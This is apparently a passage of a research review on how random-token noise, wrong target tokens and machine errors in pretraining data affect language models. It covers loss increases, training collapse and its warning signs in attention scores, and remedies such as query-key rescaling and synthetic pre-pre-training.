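| Noise in pretraining | Linear classifier | Small network |
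|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16% | 71.02% |
| 1% uniform | 71.28% | 71.55% |
| 5% uniform | 71.13% | 70.93% |
| 20% uniform | 71.26% | 71.26% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78% | 71.08% |

("Uniform" here is the ordinary noise, drawn from the whole vocabulary.)

According to the paper's abstract, random noise may harm performance on tasks, and the introduction reports a 1.5% fall in accuracy. That fall occurred only with Gaussian noise. Uniform noise barely changed the averages, even at 20%. In the table, the fall with Gaussian noise is 1.4 points and appears only with the linear classifier. More than half of it comes from one task, grading film reviews on a five-point scale.

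The model trained with Gaussian noise had a lower clean loss than the one trained with 5% uniform noise. Oddly, the models trained with noise also had a lower loss than the clean model on text from arXiv and Wikipedia. Both differences could be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one 124-million-parameter model for each kind and amount of noise.

They propose a fix for users who can't retrain the model. The method adds slight random changes to the frozen model's output and trains the classifier to respond in nearly the same way. This raised the Gaussian model's linear score by 0.9 points, but it also raised the clean model's by 0.7, so the method seems to improve classifier training in general rather than specifically correct for noise.

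### Lost clean text and harm from the noise itself

With a fixed amount of compute, noise replaces clean tokens that the model would otherwise have trained on. It may also make the model learn less from the clean tokens that remain. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing a noisy run with a shorter clean run that had the same number of clean tokens.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, report the losses needed for such a comparison. They trained 160-million-parameter models on C4, and replaced a set share of the 2,048-token training sequences with random tokens. A clean run of 20,000 updates ended with a loss of 3.506. With half the sequences replaced, the loss was 3.656, or 0.150 higher. That run had as much clean text as a clean run of 10,000 updates, which ended at 3.627. So

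- the missing clean text cost 3.627 − 3.506 = 0.121
- the noise itself cost 3.656 − 3.627 = 0.029

About four-fifths of the damage came from having less clean text. There are no matching clean runs for the lower noise ratios, but if the loss falls by the same amount each time the clean text doubles, the split looks similar:

| Sequences replaced | Loss after 20,000 updates | Total rise | From missing clean text | From the noise itself |
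|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.506 | | | |
| 10% | 3.529 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 3.582 | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 3.656 | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.029 |

These are estimates. The split could be slightly off because training changes the model less towards the end of each run, and the shorter clean run reached that stage sooner.

On the same assumption, a clean run would reach a loss of 3.656 after about 8,500 updates, so the run with 50% noise was about 42% as efficient as clean training. That is better than the 30% the talkie team reported for real OCR text, although half of the sequences in the noisy run contained nothing to learn.

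Effects on individual tasks can be larger than the effect on average loss. Guo and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters and tested them on LAMBADA, where a model must predict a passage's last word, which readers can guess only from the wider context. Replacing 15% of the sequences raised perplexity on this test from 114 to 160. On a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 61.6%.

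#### Wrong answers after real text

The noise itself does much more harm when it follows real words. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) corrupted only the tokens the model has to predict and left the text it reads intact. After "The doctor gave Reid a", the training procedure might treat "harbour" as the correct next word, with nothing to mark it as random.

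The paper's abstract describes language models as remarkably resilient because GPT-2's loss rose only from 2.87 to 3.59 when half the tokens it was trained to predict were random. Most of that rise is unavoidable. With that much noise, the best a model can do is give every real word half its usual probability and spread the other half over the whole vocabulary. Halving the probabilities adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss even if the model has learned the clean text perfectly, and the actual rise was 0.72.

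Peng and Jin had trained this model for longer, so that it saw as many correct answers as the clean one. They also ran the experiment with fixed compute:

| Random answers | Loss on clean text | Rise | Rise expected from the lower probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.865 | | |
| 9% | 2.976 | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| 23% | 3.165 | 0.300 | 0.262 |
| 33% | 3.346 | 0.481 | 0.405 |
| 50% | 3.653 | 0.788 | 0.693 |

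Lower probabilities account for at least 84% of the rise in every row. The remaining 0.02 to 0.09 includes the effect of having fewer correct answers to learn from.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. Halving the probability of every real word doesn't change how those words rank against each other, so a test that only checks the top-ranked answer might show almost no damage. But if each word were sampled at random from the model's probabilities, nearly half of the output would be gibberish.

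### Training that collapses

Noise can also make the loss climb during training and not come back down, which stops the model from learning and wastes an expensive run. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested whether random tokens cause this in models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They counted a run as collapsed if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest point for at least 600 updates.

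Whether a model collapses during training depends partly on chance. In one group of four runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the model's starting values, two collapsed. The researchers therefore trained 20 models for each setting. They also trained 20 on clean text at every model size, and none of those collapsed.

The researchers either inserted noise tokens between the real tokens of a document, which kept every word, or overwrote some of the real tokens with noise. They also varied how many different tokens the noise could contain, from five to the full vocabulary of 200,000. Noise on the web often uses a narrow range of tokens. For example, hashes, which are computer-generated codes such as "4f2a9c1e0d", contain only digits and a few letters.

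The first tests used a 540-million-parameter model with 55% noise. Training collapsed more often when the noise came from fewer different tokens, and when the researchers inserted the noise rather than overwriting text with it. The choice of which five tokens to use made almost no difference, even though some sets were extremely common in the clean text and others never appeared there.

The next experiments applied the most harmful combination, five inserted tokens, to other models. More noise led to more collapses at every size, and larger models collapsed more often than smaller ones. Increasing depth from 5 to 35 layers made training far less stable, while making each layer up to four times as wide had a limited effect.

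The deepest model had 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters. When 5% of its training tokens were noise, 3 of 20 runs (15%) collapsed, compared with none of 20 on clean text. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits the steady pattern across depths and noise ratios.

The researchers also stopped these comparison runs after about 5 billion tokens of a training schedule meant for 15 trillion, so the figures cover only early collapses. A full-length run could be more likely to fail.

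#### Attention scores as a warning sign

A model can also collapse because the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters, is too high. Zhang and colleagues found that attention scores can help tell the two causes apart. When a model processes a token, it turns that token into a vector called a query and compares it with a key, another vector, for each earlier token:

score = (query · key) / √d

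where d is the length of the vectors. The model then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give the first token more than 99.99%. Very large scores therefore make the model ignore all but one token, which can destabilise training.

The researchers recorded the largest score after 1,000 updates. When the learning rate was too high, collapses began in settings where this score exceeded about 4,000. When the data was noisy, they began at about 1,800, and the score never reached 4,000, even at noise ratios where every run failed. If a run collapses with a score between these two values, that therefore points to noisy data as the cause. The model's parameters also grew as the researchers raised the learning rate, but not as they added noise.

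The same two thresholds held for every model size tested, but other developers can't reuse them unchanged. An earlier study of high learning rates put the threshold at 10,000 after 2,000 updates, so the value depends on the training schedule and on when it is measured.

Cleaning the data was the best remedy, because noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in runs that did not collapse. The other remedy was to rescale the queries and keys before comparing them, which stops the attention scores from growing so large. At 70% noise, all 20 runs of the 540-million-parameter model collapsed without rescaling, and none collapsed with it.

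#### Why few tokens and many layers might matter

Zhang and colleagues measured these patterns but don't fully explain them. One possible explanation is that a small set of noise tokens gives the model an easy rule to overlearn. At 55% noise, each of five noise tokens makes up 11% of the tokens the model reads, compared with about one in 360,000 for each noise token drawn from the full vocabulary.

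To predict the next real word, the model has to ignore the inserted tokens. With only five of them, repeated updates can push the attention scores in the same direction, so that real words stand out more and more. This would also explain why inserting is worse than overwriting, because insertion leaves every real word in place and ignoring the noise then improves predictions more. The explanation fits the finding that the scores rose because the query and key vectors grew longer, not because they became more similar in direction.

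Depth may matter because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so an extreme value in one layer can disrupt all the later ones. A deeper model also has more layers that could fail. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

None of Ru and colleagues' models collapsed during training, perhaps because nearly everything in the design favoured stability. Most of the models had only 12 layers, and the main noise consisted of random tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary and kept separate from the real text.

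Peng and Jin also drew their noise from the whole vocabulary, but when a third or more of the answers were random, training failed until they increased the batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update. They doubled it for 33% noise and raised it twelvefold for 50%. In a large batch, random answers partly cancel out because they push the parameters in unrelated directions, while correct answers tend to push them in similar directions.

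Some large models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zhang and colleagues found that these models collapsed about as often as ordinary ones that used the same number of parameters per token, even though one expert might have received most of the noise and become unstable.

### Noisy tokens that predict other noisy tokens

Random tokens don't help predict the next one, but a model can still waste computation searching them for patterns. Guo and colleagues call this noise self-modelling, and measured it as the share of attention from noisy tokens that went to earlier noisy tokens. In models trained from scratch with 30% noise, this share grew during training.

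They found that a short first stage of training on synthetic sequences reduced it. The sequences came from 1,000 untrained recurrent neural networks with random parameters. Recurrent networks are simple networks that produce one token at a time and keep a running memory of what came before. The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on earlier ones, so a model can learn a pattern from them.

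The 1-billion-parameter models trained on 65 million synthetic tokens in the first stage. At 15% noise, the model then reached the ordinary model's final loss with 49% less natural text. The saving falls to about 45% if the synthetic tokens are counted.

The pattern in the sequences seems to matter more than the extra training. A first stage of purely random tokens helped very little. Sequences that copied only how often single tokens, pairs or triples occurred in the synthetic text did not help much either, so the benefit must depend on longer patterns.

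The first stage helped the model ignore noise only after the main training had begun. At the start of the main training, attention between noisy tokens was higher than in a model without the first stage. Within 2,000 updates it was lower, mostly because of changes in the later layers.

The first stage also helps when there is no noise, so better handling of noise does not explain the whole gain. In the 160-million-parameter models, it lowered the loss by 0.057 at 50% noise and by 0.024 on clean text. The advantage at 50% noise shrank to 0.031 when the main training was twice as long. The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of C4, so the 49% saving may not hold for training runs thousands of times longer.

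### Random tokens and real machine errors

OCR, speech recognition and machine translation rarely produce uniformly random tokens. A badly stained scan might come close, but symbol filters should catch most of those pages. The small effects in Ru and colleagues' work are explained by the assumption that noise and real text never begin alike. That assumption fails for fluent errors such as "The doctor gave Reid an order", which begins exactly like the correct sentence. In this respect, machine errors are closer to the wrong answers that Peng and Jin used than to random tokens.

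Machine errors also tend to repeat. OCR software that reads t as l will make that mistake throughout a book, so its errors don't cancel out as random ones do. Peng and Jin tested repeated errors with image classifiers instead of language models. When half the training labels were wrong at random, the classifier identified 85% of a set of small photographs correctly. When every wrong label named the next category in the list, so that all mislabelled cats had the same label, accuracy fell to 41%.

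When a third of the labels were wrong, the two kinds of error did about equal damage (89% and 88%). When half are wrong, the repeated wrong label is as common as the right one, so the classifier has little basis for choosing between them. Consistent machine errors should therefore matter most for rare facts.

One test in the same study used errors made by a language model. The researchers trained an English-German translation model on data in which half the target sentences came from an early, poorly trained version of the model. Its loss was 31.5% higher than with clean data, compared with a 17.9% increase for a model that summarises news articles. Peng and Jin think the summarising model was less affected because the long articles gave it more information, but translation and summarising differ in many other ways. The compute was fixed, so both figures include the effect of training on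 fewer good examples.

### Model size

Mohri and colleagues found that larger models handled unfiltered web text better, while Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to collapse. These findings can both be true, because a larger model has more room to learn noise and real text separately, but this helps only if training doesn't collapse. The web text that Mohri and colleagues used also contains far more that is worth learning than strings made from five random tokens.

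The models in these experiments were much smaller than current leading models. Ru and colleagues stopped at 774 million parameters, Guo and colleagues at 1 billion and Zhang and colleagues at 5.2 billion. The trend with depth raises concern about much deeper models, but rescaling the queries and keys prevented every collapse in the one model on which researchers tried it. It is less clear whether noise reduces learning more in very large models than in smaller ones, because nobody has published a comparison at that scale.
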